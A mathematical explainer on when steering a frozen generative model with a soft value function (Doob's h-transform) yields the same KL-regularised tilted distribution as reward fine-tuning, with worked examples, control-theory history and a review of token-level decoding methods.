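# When steering a frozen model with a value estimate equals fine-tuning it

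## Two ways to make a generative model produce higher-reward outputs

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or other data by sampling from a probability distribution. Developers train it on many examples, and the resulting base model imitates the bad examples as well as the good ones. Users usually want something narrower, such as correct answers, images that match a caption, or proteins that bind to a chosen target. If a numerical score, called the reward, can measure what they want, there are two ways to make the model produce higher-scoring outputs. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights (the numbers set by training) so that it produces such outputs on its own. Steering leaves the weights frozen and adjusts each step of generation using an estimate of the reward that the finished output will earn.

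Fine-tuning requires a training run, while steering requires a change to the sampling code, but ideally both produce the same distribution over outputs. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives steering and fine-tuning a single theoretical objective. Dai and Du (2026) do the same for language models in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*.

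### Generation as a chain of small steps

A language model generates one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens produced so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

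p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) calls the prompt together with the tokens so far the context, or state. Because the state contains the whole past, generation is a Markov process, a random process whose next step depends only on the current state.

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, works on the whole output at once. Training adds random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise remains. The developers choose this noising process, but no formula gives its reverse, so a network learns the reverse steps from data (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026). To make a new image, the sampler draws pure noise and applies the learned denoising steps in sequence. Each denoising step depends only on the current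 noisy image, so this too is a Markov process.

*Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, a tutorial post, uses one notation for language models and diffusion models. A language model starts from a user's prompt and adds a token to its state at each step, while a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, keeping the state the same size. In both cases, only the final state receives a reward. A half-written proof or a half-denoised image has no score of its own, although every step so far has narrowed what the final score can be.

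### Reward with a penalty for leaving the base model

The reward r(y) is a number computed from a finished output y. It might come from unit tests run on code, or from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of steering methods, uses predicted aesthetic scores for images and measures of stability or binding strength for proteins.

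Maximising expected reward and nothing else would be a poor goal. The best solution would put all probability on whatever output scores highest, and with an imperfect reward that output may simply exploit a mistake in the scoring. The usual remedy is to charge the new model for its distance from the base model. The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a model π and the base model p it is

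KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / p(y) ),

with the sum running over all outputs y. It is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of how much more likely π makes them than p does, on a logarithmic scale. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions agree. If π ever produces an output that p cannot produce, it is infinite. It is also asymmetric: as Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, points out, swapping the two distributions generally changes the value.

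The objective is then

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖p),

where E_π denotes the average over outputs of π and β > 0 is the penalty strength. A large β keeps π close to the base model, and a small β lets reward dominate. With a language model the objective applies to each prompt separately, and the formulas below leave the prompt out. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, state the objective in this form and describe it as the one that fine-tuning for reward typically maximises. Notation varies a good deal between papers. Uehara and colleagues write α for β and Dai and Du write λ, while Lu uses the letter β for the inverse quantity, so that a large β there means a weak penalty.

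### The best possible distribution, and the distance from it

This objective has an exact solution, which is unusual for a training objective and is the reason a comparison between steering and fine-tuning is possible at all. Define the tilted distribution

p*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

It takes the base model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and divides by Z so that the total is one. To see that p* is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

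r(y) = β · log( p*(y) / p(y) ) + β · log Z.

Now put this expression into J. The average reward under π becomes β·E_π[log(p*/p)] + β·log Z, and the penalty is β·E_π[log(π/p)]. The base model p cancels between them, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖p*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it vanishes only when π equals p*. So p* is the one maximiser, its objective value is β·log Z, and every other model falls short by a known amount:

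J(p*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖p*).

Take a toy model with three possible outputs, A, B and C, that earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Output | Reward | Base model | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.700 | 0.353 | 0.092 |
| B | 1 | 0.200 | 0.274 | 0.193 |
| C | 2 | 0.100 | 0.373 | 0.715 |

With β = 1, the tilted distribution raises the average reward from 0.40 to 1.02 and reaches an objective value of 0.684. The base model has no penalty and reaches 0.400, which is 0.284 lower. A model that always produces C, the highest-scoring answer, gets the full reward of 2, but its penalty of log 10 (about 2.303) reduces its objective value to −0.303, below that of the base model.

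Tilting multiplies the odds between two outputs by a factor that depends only on their difference in reward. If one output's reward is higher by β, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by e, about 2.72. Outputs with equal reward keep their relative probabilities, so tilting preserves the base model's variety among them. An output with zero probability under the base model stays at zero whatever its reward.

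Two familiar tasks are special cases. In the first, the reward is 1 for a response that passes a test and 0 for one that fails. Dai and Du note that as β shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution becomes the base model conditioned on passing, so failing responses disappear and passing ones keep their relative probabilities. In the second, Lu sets the reward for an image to the log probability that it has a certain label. With a penalty strength of one, the tilted distribution is exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for images with that label.

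The shortfall identity also limits how far a model's outputs can be from p*. By a standard inequality that Lu quotes, the probabilities that two distributions give to any event differ by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. Combined with the identity, this means that the probability a model with shortfall δ gives to any event differs from the probability under p* by at most √(δ/(2β)). This bound is looser when β is smaller. With β = 0.1, a model whose objective value is only 0.01 below the maximum could still differ from p* by up to 22 percentage points on some event. A fine-tuned model can therefore be nearly optimal by its training objective and still produce a noticeably different mix of outputs from p*.

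### Two routes to the tilted distribution

The formula for p* does not by itself provide a way to sample from it. The constant Z sums over every possible output, and for a language model the number of terms grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens.

Rejection sampling avoids computing Z by drawing complete outputs from the base model and accepting each with a probability that rises with its reward. It gives exact samples from p* whenever the reward has a known upper limit. For a pass/fail reward in the limit of small β, Dai and Du put the expected number of outputs drawn at one divided by the base model's pass rate, so a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts takes 10,000 outputs on average. Most of that computation is wasted on responses that the sampler completes even though they went wrong early.

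Steering leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adjusts its probabilities during sampling. At each step, the sampler multiplies the probability of each continuation by a factor that reflects the exponentiated reward expected from it. Probability theorists call this rule Doob's h-transform. The value function is β times the logarithm of that expectation, and it scores a partial output on the same scale as the reward. Rohatgi and colleagues show that sampling token by token in this way, with the exact value function, draws from p*.

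Fine-tuning searches among the distributions that a network can represent. Write π_θ for the distribution that a network with weights θ produces. By the shortfall identity, the weights that maximise J also minimise KL(π_θ‖p*). Reinforcement learning, the most common method, samples outputs, scores them and adjusts θ to make the better ones more likely. This moves π_θ towards p*, even though p* does not appear in the training objective. Blondel and colleagues therefore describe this training as distillation, because it compresses the tilted distribution, known only through a formula, into a network that can sample from it one token at a time.

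### The sense in which the two are equal

We call the steered model and the fine-tuned model equal if they give every finished output the same probability. Comparing their outputs then can't distinguish them, no matter how many samples we draw.

For language models, the equality also holds for next-token probabilities. Blondel and colleagues use the fact that a distribution over whole responses determines the next-token probabilities, and vice versa. If a steered and a fine-tuned language model have the same distribution over finished responses, they must therefore have the same next-token probabilities at every prefix they can reach. The same is not guaranteed for the intermediate steps of diffusion models, because two samplers can pass through different noisy images and still finish with the same distribution of clean ones.

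Even where the equality holds, the two methods differ in their weights and in how they use computation. A steered system keeps the old weights and adds something that supplies values, often a second network, while a fine-tuned model is a single network with new weights. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once and little for each later output, whereas steering uses extra computation on every output. Which method takes less overall depends mostly on how many outputs one needs for the same reward.

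The two methods differ most clearly when the reward changes. A fine-tuned model keeps producing outputs suited to the old reward until someone retrains it. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on steering video models, argues against fine-tuning on the grounds that the criterion may change between tasks or users, and each new criterion would need substantial computation. A steered model needs a new value function but no change to the generator. This advantage is smaller when the value function is a network that has to be trained on the new reward.

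Equality of outputs depends on three conditions:

1. **The value is exact.** Steering reaches p* only if the value function is right at every partial output the sampler visits. Rohatgi and colleagues observe that computing it is typically intractable, so practical methods work with approximations.
2. **The sampling is exact.** The sampler has to carry out the corrected steps faithfully, from the right starting point. A language model can manage this by computing the corrected probability of every token and rescaling, if it can afford a value for each. A diffusion sampler approximates a continuous process by finitely many steps, and, as *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* warns, it can introduce a bias at the outset if its starting noise does not follow the distribution that the tilted target requires.
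3. **Fine-tuning reaches its optimum.** The network must be able to represent p*, and training must find the weights that do so. When the network cannot match p*, Dai and Du expect the objective to favour models that concentrate on a few of its high-probability regions. Such a model can earn a high reward while it omits many of the good outputs that exact steering would still produce.

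## Why reweighting outcomes changes each step by a value function

The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of each finished output by exp(r(y)/β). A sampler, however, has to choose the first token before there is any output to score. Doob's h-transform gets around this by using the average of the weights that could still result. For a partial output s, the h-function is

h(s) = E_p[ exp(r(y)/β) | s ],

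the average weight of the outputs that the base model produces when it continues from s. At a finished output there is nothing left to average, so h(y) = exp(r(y)/β). At the empty output s₀ the average covers everything the model can produce, so h(s₀) = Z, the normalising constant of the tilted distribution.

### The proof for discrete steps

The h-function equals its own average one step later:

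h(s) = Σ p(s′ | s) · h(s′),

with the sum running over the possible next states s′. This holds because the base model continues from s by drawing some s′ and then continuing from there. Averaging the final weight over the continuations of s′ gives h(s′), and averaging again over s′ gives h(s). Probabilists call a quantity with this property a martingale. As the base model generates, h goes up and down, but its expected change at every step is zero.

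Now define new step probabilities by

p*(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) · h(s′) / h(s).

None of them is negative, and by the averaging property they sum to h(s)/h(s) = 1, so they are proper probabilities. An output y passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T = y. Multiplying the new probabilities along this route gives

p(y) · [h(s₁)/h(s₀)] · [h(s₂)/h(s₁)] · … · [h(y)/h(s_{T−1})] = p(y) · h(y)/h(s₀).

Each intermediate h appears once above the line and once below, so they all cancel. What remains is p(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is the tilted distribution.

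Lu proves the same result for denoising chains, starting instead with the tilted distribution over whole trajectories and computing how the next state depends on the current one. The transition probability is again the base probability times h(s′)/h(s). Diffusion models start from a random state, so the distribution of that state must also be reweighted by h. Since V = β·log h, the factor h(s′)/h(s) equals exp((V(s′) − V(s))/β). Adding a constant to the reward multiplies every h by the same number, which leaves the sampler unchanged, so only differences in value matter.

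### A two-token example

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each of them a or b. The first token is a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. The second token is b with probability 0.1 after a, and with probability 0.5 after b. The reward favours texts that end in b: the weight exp(r/β) is 9 for those texts and 1 for the others. Then

h(a) = 0.1 · 9 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.8
h(b) = 0.5 · 9 + 0.5 · 1 = 5
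Z = 0.8 · 1.8 + 0.2 · 5 = 2.44

After reweighting, the first token is b with probability 0.2 · 5/2.44 = 0.41, about double its base probability. The reward doesn't depend on the first token, but starting with b makes a high-reward ending more likely. The second token is b with probability 0.1 · 9/1.8 = 0.5 after a, and 0.5 · 9/5 = 0.9 after b.

| Text | Base model | Weight | Base × weight / 2.44 | Product of the corrected steps |
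|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.72 | 1 | 0.295 | 0.590 × 0.5 = 0.295 |
| ab | 0.08 | 9 | 0.295 | 0.590 × 0.5 = 0.295 |
| ba | 0.10 | 1 | 0.041 | 0.410 × 0.1 = 0.041 |
| bb | 0.10 | 9 | 0.369 | 0.410 × 0.9 = 0.369 |

Reweighting raises the share of texts ending in b from 0.18 to 0.66. Correcting only the second token would raise it to just 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.58, because the sampler would still start with a too often.

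Taking the average after the exponential also matters. Exponentiating the expected reward of each first token instead would give factors of 1.25 for a and 3 for b, and the first token would be b with probability 0.38 instead of 0.41. This shortcut undervalues b in particular because the ending is most uncertain after b. Lu shows that the two calculations agree to first order when the reward is weak relative to β, and differ more as it gets stronger.

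### Conditioning on an event

If the weight is 1 for outputs in some set and 0 for all others, h(s) is simply the probability that the base model ends up in the set when it continues from s. The h-transform then reduces to Bayes' rule:

p(s′ | s, success) = p(s′ | s) · P(success | s′) / P(success | s).

A gambler bets one coin at a time on a fair toss and stops on reaching either 0 or N coins. The chance of reaching N from k coins is h(k) = k/N. Among the games that reach N, a gambler with k coins wins the next toss with probability ½ · (k+1)/k. This is 0.55 with 10 coins, close to a fair toss, but 1 with one coin, because a loss would end the game at 0. The correction is large only where the next step strongly affects the outcome.

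Any reward with an upper limit can be treated as conditioning on acceptance by the rejection sampling described earlier. In the two-token example, suppose a sampler keeps every text that ends in b and one in nine of the others at random. Its chance of keeping a text is 2.44/9 = 0.27 before the first token, 1.8/9 = 0.20 if that token is a, and 5/9 = 0.56 if it is b. So h is proportional to the probability of eventual acceptance. Rejection sampling discards 73% of its texts here, while the h-transform draws from the same distribution without discarding any.

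### The continuous form

For diffusion models it is convenient to let the steps become infinitely small. The base process is then a stochastic differential equation,

dX = b(X, t) dt + σ dB.

Here b is the drift, σ is the noise level, and B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path. Its changes over separate time intervals are independent and Gaussian, each with variance equal to the interval's length. In a short time dt, the state moves by b·dt plus Gaussian noise of variance σ²dt. The h-function now also depends on time, and h(x, t) is the average of exp(r(X_T)/β) over base paths that are at x at time t, where T is the final time.

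The h-transform multiplies the probability of each next state x′ by h(x′). Over a very short step, log h is nearly a straight line with slope ∇log h, so this factor is the exponential of a linear function. Multiplying a Gaussian by such a factor shifts its mean by its variance times the slope and leaves the variance as it was. The mean therefore moves by σ²dt·∇log h, and the steered process is

dX = [ b(X, t) + σ² ∇log h(X, t) ] dt + σ dB.

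The noise stays the same, and the drift gains the term σ²∇log h, which points in the direction where the expected weight rises fastest. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) derives this equation rigorously by treating h/Z as a likelihood ratio that evolves over time. Its noise level is √2, so its correction is 2∇log h.

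### The same drift as the solution of a control problem

One can also arrive at this drift by asking for the best trade-off between reward and effort. Add a push σu to the drift, where u may depend on the state and the time, and charge (β/2)|u|² per unit of time for it. The aim is to maximise

E[ r(X_T) − (β/2) ∫ |u|² dt ].

Let V(x, t) be the highest expected total still available from x at time t. Over a short interval, the controller pays the cost of its push and then stands at a new state with a new V. With the best push, the expected gain in V exactly covers the cost. Written out, this is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

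−∂V/∂t = max over u of { (b + σu)·∇V + (σ²/2) ΔV − (β/2)|u|² }, with V(x, T) = r(x).

ΔV is the sum of the second derivatives of V. It appears because random movements change the average of a curved function even when they average to zero themselves. The expression in braces is a quadratic in u, and its maximum is at u = (σ/β)∇V. Putting this back gives

−∂V/∂t = b·∇V + (σ²/2) ΔV + (σ²/(2β)) |∇V|².

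The squared gradient makes the equation nonlinear, and in many dimensions nonlinear equations of this kind are very hard to solve. Now substitute V = β·log h. The second derivative of a logarithm contains a term −|∇h|²/h², and this cancels the squared gradient exactly, leaving

−∂h/∂t = b·∇h + (σ²/2) Δh, with h(x, T) = exp(r(x)/β).

This equation is linear. It is the continuous version of the averaging property, and its solution is the expectation that defined h. The optimal control adds the same drift as before, σu = (σ²/β)∇V = σ²∇log h.

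The cancellation depends on how control is penalised. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, Kappen (2005) uses a general cost matrix R and noise covariance ν, and finds that the logarithm linearises the equation when Rν is a scalar λ times the identity matrix. Control must therefore be penalised more heavily in directions with less noise. In the problem above, the penalty for changing the drift by v is (β/2σ²)|v|², so R is β/σ², ν is σ², and λ is β.

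Kappen gives an example in which the optimal control differs sharply from what one would do without noise. A particle moves randomly sideways as it approaches a wall with two narrow slits, at +1 and −1, and has to pass through one of them. With control cost R = 1 and T the time left before the wall, the optimal push is

u = (1/T) · ( tanh(x/(νT)) − x ).

Suppose ν = 1 and a particle is at x = 0.5. With two units of time left, the push is about −0.13, towards the middle and away from the nearer slit. With half a unit left, it is about +0.52, towards that slit. When plenty of time is left, the noise alone may carry the particle to either side, so if the controller chose a slit early, it would need effort to hold the particle to that choice. The best policy is to keep the particle between the slits until the time left, T, falls to about 1/ν, and then steer it to one of them. A controller that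 ignored the noise would steer towards the nearer slit from the start.

Linearity also makes it possible to estimate h by simulating the uncontrolled process forwards and averaging the weights at the end. In another two-slit problem, Kappen found that with 100,000 runs of plain simulation, the errors in the estimated value reached about 6 at some starting points, because most runs hit the wall and contributed nothing to the average. When a rough solution guided the simulations towards the slits, the errors were at most about 0.1 with only 100 runs from each starting point.

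### Why the control cost is the KL divergence

The quadratic charge for control may look like an arbitrary choice, but it is the KL penalty in another form. Over a short time dt, the steered and base processes make Gaussian steps with the same variance, σ²dt, and with means that differ by σu·dt. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. Here that is σ²|u|²dt²/(2σ²dt) = ½|u|²dt. The divergence between whole paths is the expected sum over their steps:

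KL(P_u ‖ P₀) = ½ E_u ∫ |u|² dt,

where P_u and P₀ are the distributions over paths with and without the push, both from the same starting state.

Girsanov's theorem turns this step-by-step argument into an exact statement in continuous time. It gives the likelihood ratio between the two path distributions, which for a path of the steered process has the logarithm

log(dP_u/dP₀) = ∫ u·dB + ½ ∫ |u|² dt.

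The first integral adds up pushes multiplied by fresh, independent noise, so its average is zero under standard technical conditions. Averaging the rest gives the formula above. Both processes must have the same noise level, because otherwise an observer could tell them apart from any stretch of path, however short, and the KL divergence would be infinite. Steering with a finite KL divergence can therefore change the drift but not the noise level.

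The control objective is now E[r(X_T)] − β·KL(P_u‖P₀). It differs from the fine-tuning objective J only in penalising the divergence between paths rather than between finished outputs. The path divergence is never smaller than the output divergence, because discarding everything except the endpoint cannot increase a KL divergence. The two are equal for the h-transform. By the telescoping argument, its likelihood ratio against the base process is exp(r(X_T)/β)/Z, which depends only on the path's endpoint, so the steered process keeps the base model's proportions among paths that share an endpoint. The maximum of the control objective is therefore β·log Z, the same as for J.

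The comparison also shows that any controlled process that produces the tilted distribution at time T must have a path divergence of at least KL(p*‖p), and that the h-transform achieves this minimum.

The added drift can grow without limit near the final time. The extreme case is a diffusion bridge, which forces the process to hit one chosen point. For Brownian motion with σ = 1 and target y, the added drift is (y − x)/(T − t), which diverges as t approaches T. The bridge's KL divergence from the base process is infinite because the base process has zero probability of hitting one exact point. Chang and colleagues rule out such cases over the whole interval by assuming Novikov's condition, which requires the exponential of the accumulated squared guidance to have a finite average. They also show that their equation holds without the condition on any interval that stops short of the final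 time, which is enough for samplers that stop slightly early.

### Brownian motion with a linear reward

One case can be worked out completely by hand. Let the base process be Brownian motion from 0 over one unit of time, with no drift and σ = 1, and let r(x)/β = cx for some constant c. From position x at time t, the endpoint is Gaussian with mean x and variance 1 − t, so

h(x, t) = E[ exp(c·X₁) | X_t = x ] = exp( cx + c²(1 − t)/2 ).

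The gradient of log h is c at every point and time, so the steered process is Brownian motion with constant drift c. Its endpoint has the distribution N(c, 1), a Gaussian with mean c and variance 1. Direct tilting gives the same distribution, since multiplying the density of N(0, 1) by exp(cx) and normalising produces N(c, 1).

By Girsanov's theorem, a constant push u = c over unit time gives a path KL divergence of c²/2. This matches the KL divergence between the endpoint distributions N(c, 1) and N(0, 1). The expected value of r/β is c², so the net objective in units of β is c² − c²/2 = c²/2, which equals log Z because Z = h(0, 0) = exp(c²/2).

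Other controls can reach the same endpoint distribution but change the paths more, as measured by half the integral of the squared push over time. A process with no push for the first half of the time and a push of 2c for the second half also ends at N(c, 1), but this measure is ½ · (2c)² · ½ = c², twice its value for the steady push. Only the steady push reaches this endpoint distribution with the smallest possible change to the paths.

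### How probability theory and control theory came to share the result

The transform is named after Joseph Doob, who published *Conditional brownian motion and the boundary limits of harmonic functions* in 1957. The value of a harmonic function at any point is its average over a sphere centered on that point, which is the spatial counterpart of the averaging property of h.

The logarithm has a separate history, which Kappen traces to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, crediting its first use in control theory to Wendell Fleming. In *Exit Probabilities and Optimal Stochastic Control* (1978), Fleming studied how likely a process with very small noise is to leave a region through a particular part of its boundary. He assigned each exit point a cost Φ and took the average g of exp(−Φ/ε), where ε sets the size of the noise. The function g solves a linear equation, and Fleming proved that J = −ε·log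 g is the minimum cost in a control problem where the controller chooses the drift. With Φ = −r and ε in the role of β, g is the h-function and J is minus the value function. To study exit through one part of the boundary, Fleming set the cost to zero there and very large elsewhere, which amounts to using a steep reward to approximate conditioning on that exit.

Fleming wanted to estimate the probabilities of rare events, and the control problem gave him a new way to derive formulas that Ventcel and Freidlin had already found. By 1983, in a congress lecture titled *Optimal Control of Markov Processes*, he presented the logarithmic transformation as a method for Markov processes in general, including those that jump between states. He also credited M. Day with observing that the change of probabilities amounts to conditioning, which links the control problem to Doob's subject.

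A related problem is to make a diffusion end in a prescribed distribution, rather than earn a reward. As described in *Diffusion Bridge Mixture Transports, Schrödinger Bridge Problems and Generative Modeling* (2023), Jamison constructed the required process with an h-transform in 1975, and in 1991 Paolo Dai Pra characterised the h in its drift as the solution of a stochastic control problem. The control minimises the energy ½E∫|u|²dt, which Girsanov's theorem identifies with KL divergence. Mitter and Newton applied similar reasoning to Bayesian estimation. According to Raginsky's *A Variational Approach to Sampling in Diffusion Processes* (2024), they showed that one can sample a hidden signal, given noisy observations of it, by adding a drift to the signal's own process.

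In 2005 Kappen used the linear equation to compute optimal controls by simulation. The worked examples were small slit problems like the ones above, but Kappen expected the method to be useful for complex systems such as robot arms. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Emanuel Todorov found the discrete counterpart. Todorov's controller directly rescales the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. Exponentiating the value function makes the Bellman equation, the step-by-step condition for optimal control, linear. If there are no other penalties along the way, that linear equation is the averaging property of h. In later lecture slides, Todorov calls the exponentiated value the "desirability function". The supplement to *Efficient computation of optimal actions* derives the relationship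 between the discrete and continuous versions.

Todorov's version is the closest to language generation because its controller assigns a probability to each possible next state, as a language model does to each possible next token. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* later used this version to model human planning. The Markov chain represents a person's default behaviour, and the optimal policy multiplies each default probability by exp(v/λ) and normalises. Replacing the default behaviour with a base model and λ with β gives the rule for steering a frozen model.

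## Language models: the value function as a correction to next-token probabilities

In a language model, the next state is the current text with one more token at the end, so the h-transform becomes a rule for choosing tokens. Write s·v for the text s followed by the token v. The steered model produces v with probability

p*(v | s) = p(v | s) · h(s·v) / Σ_w p(w | s) · h(s·w),

with the sum running over the vocabulary. The sum equals h(s), by the averaging property, so the sampler gets h(s) when it rescales and doesn't have to know it in advance.

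Inside the network this multiplication is an addition. For every token a language model computes a score ℓ(v), called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Since log h = V/β, the steered logits are

ℓ*(v) = ℓ(v) + V(s·v)/β.

In the earlier two-token example, the base model's log probabilities for the first token are −0.22 for a and −1.61 for b. Adding log 1.8 = 0.59 for a and log 5 = 1.61 for b gives 0.36 and 0.00. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41, as before.

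### The soft Bellman recursion

Taking β times the logarithm of the averaging property gives a recursion for the value function:

V(s) = β · log Σ_v p(v | s) · exp( V(s·v)/β ), with V(y) = r(y) for a finished text y.

This is the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the ordinary Bellman equation's maximum over next actions with a smoothed maximum. This smoothed maximum approaches the highest attainable value as β shrinks to zero, and the plain average as β grows. In the example, rewards of 0 and log 9 = 2.20 are equally likely after prefix b. With β = 1, the soft value there is 1.61, between the average of 1.10 and the maximum of 2.20.

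The same quantity solves a one-token version of the fine-tuning objective:

V(s) = max over q of { E_q[V(s·v)] − β · KL(q ‖ p(· | s)) },

where q is any distribution over the next token. As in the control problem, V(s) therefore allows for all the corrections still to come.

Blondel and colleagues, in a paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, derive this recursion from the chain rule of probability and show that it works in both directions. They compare two kinds of model. An energy-based model gives each whole response a score R(y) and a probability proportional to exp(R(y)). The tilted distribution is of this kind, with R = r/β + log p. A next-token model gives a score q(s, v) to each token in its context. To convert the first into the second, split R into a sum of token rewards ρ(s, v), placing the whole external reward on the last token if it has no natural division.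 Then set

q(s, v) = ρ(s, v) + log Σ_w exp( q(s·v, w) ),

without the second term when v ends the text. In the example this gives q = log(0.8 · 1.8) = log 1.44 for a first token a and q = log(0.2 · 5) = log 1 for b, which are the steered logits again.

The conversion is a bijection, so each set of token rewards corresponds to exactly one set of next-token scores, and the two models give every response the same probability. The amount of computation depends heavily on the direction. Converting next-token scores to rewards takes one subtraction per token and a sum over the vocabulary at each position, or about five million operations for 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. Converting rewards to next-token scores requires working backwards from every possible ending, which is as infeasible as computing Z directly.

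Blondel and colleagues checked the result on models small enough to compute every sum exactly. An energy-based transformer that processes the whole text at once and a next-token transformer that uses only the preceding text converged to the same loss, and the formula converted one model's scores into the other's. The theorem assumes that q can be any function. A real next-token network has to fit both the immediate score and a summary of all possible continuations, using only the text so far, and nobody has yet established how much harder this is than scoring finished texts. If the network gets q slightly wrong, the bound on its distance from the target grows with the length of the response.

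### Why the final reward is the wrong score for a prefix

It is tempting to skip the recursion and apply the reward function to the unfinished text. Suppose a sampler replaces h with some other positive score g that agrees with h only on finished texts. Let N(s) = Σ p(v | s)·g(s·v) be the average of g one token later. Multiplying the steps together gives a finished text y of T tokens the probability

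p(y) · g(y) · [1/N(s₀)] · [g(s₁)/N(s₁)] · … · [g(s_{T−1})/N(s_{T−1})].

The first two factors are what the tilted distribution requires, and 1/N(s₀) is a constant. The remaining factors cancel if g has the averaging property, and otherwise they generally differ from text to text. A prefix with g above N scores higher than its continuations do on average, so the sampler produces texts that pass through it too often.

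In the two-token example, treating the first token as a finished text gives a weight of 9 to b and 1 to a, so the first token is b with probability 0.69 instead of 0.41. The share of texts that end in b rises to 0.78, above the target of 0.66. The sampler upweights b at the first token, where b earns no reward directly, and again at the second.

With other rewards, the same shortcut gives no guidance. Almost every half-written program fails its unit tests, so every candidate token usually gets the same factor. Learned reward models can also score partial texts unreliably. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on comparisons between complete texts may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones, because its training doesn't constrain those scores. The paper identifies this problem in ARGS, a decoding method that uses such a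 model to choose tokens. It proposes also training on partial texts, each labeled preferred or rejected to match the full text it came from.

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) had already sampled texts from the base model, labelled each by whether it had a desired attribute, and trained a classifier to predict the label from every prefix. The classifier's output estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, which is the h-function for a pass/fail reward. In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete 154 couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, given the first line of each. The completion needed the right metre and rhyme and had to end the sentence. The base model never succeeded, a version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and the steered model succeeded 44% of the time. In one success, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables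 the steered model wrote "pretty", which doesn't rhyme but left one syllable for "clear".

### Correcting tokens, blocks and hidden states

The exact rule needs h for every possible next token, which may mean 50,000 evaluations to generate one token. Practical methods reduce this work in several ways, and some of them change the target even when h is exact.

| How the sampler applies h | Output distribution when h is exact |
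|---|---|
| Reweights every token in the vocabulary | The tilted distribution |
| Reweights a shortlist of probable tokens and drops the rest | An approximation in which dropped tokens never appear |
| Draws a block of tokens and accepts it with probability proportional to h | The tilted distribution |
| Draws K blocks and keeps the one with the highest h | A different distribution, set by K and the block length |
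| Adds one vector per position before the logits | Usually unable to match the tilted distribution |

Yang and Klein use a shortlist of the 200 tokens with the highest base probabilities. They found that this works well in practice, but it fails when the best continuation starts with a token the base model rarely uses. They also note that the shortlist and the classifier's errors both prevent the method from guaranteeing the attribute.

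A scorer that covers the whole vocabulary can still be wrong if it estimates the wrong quantity. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a "prefix scorer" to predict the plain expected reward when the base model continues from a partial text, then add a multiple of this prediction to the logits. The resulting sampler solves a token-by-token objective that weighs the gain in expected reward against the KL divergence of the next token alone. It values each prefix as if the base model would write the rest uncorrected, whereas the soft value includes the effect of later corrections. The same shortcut gave 0.38 instead of 0.41 for the first token in the example. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is more restrictive than the sequence-level one.

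A scorer can also score blocks of several tokens, which takes far fewer evaluations. Rohatgi and colleagues define a step as either a token or a chunk of tokens, and the telescoping proof holds for both. The sampler uses rejection sampling on each block, accepting it with probability proportional to h. With one-token blocks in the example, the sampler would always accept b and would accept a with probability 1.8/5 = 0.36. The first token would then be b with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 · 0.36) = 0.41, after about two draws on average.

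Rejection sampling at each step can take exponentially less computation than rejection sampling on finished texts. The computation for the stepwise method depends on the number of steps multiplied by the largest factor by which steering raises the probability of any single step. For finished texts, it depends on the largest factor by which steering raises the probability of a whole output. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that this factor can reach 2^H over H steps even if no single step more than doubles in probability. Sampling in longer blocks brings the computation closer to that required for finished texts.

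Mudgal and colleagues instead draw K blocks and keep the one with the highest score. In the example, with one-token blocks, the first token is then b with probability 0.36 for K = 2 and 0.49 for K = 3, and the probability approaches 1 as K grows. No K gives exactly 0.41, the exact rule's probability. The method still raises reward effectively. It matched the reward of best-of-K over whole responses with K up to ten times smaller, and a user can start reading after the first block. Choosing among the K blocks at random in proportion to h, instead of taking the best, would give 0.28 for K = 2 and approach the exact rule as K increases.

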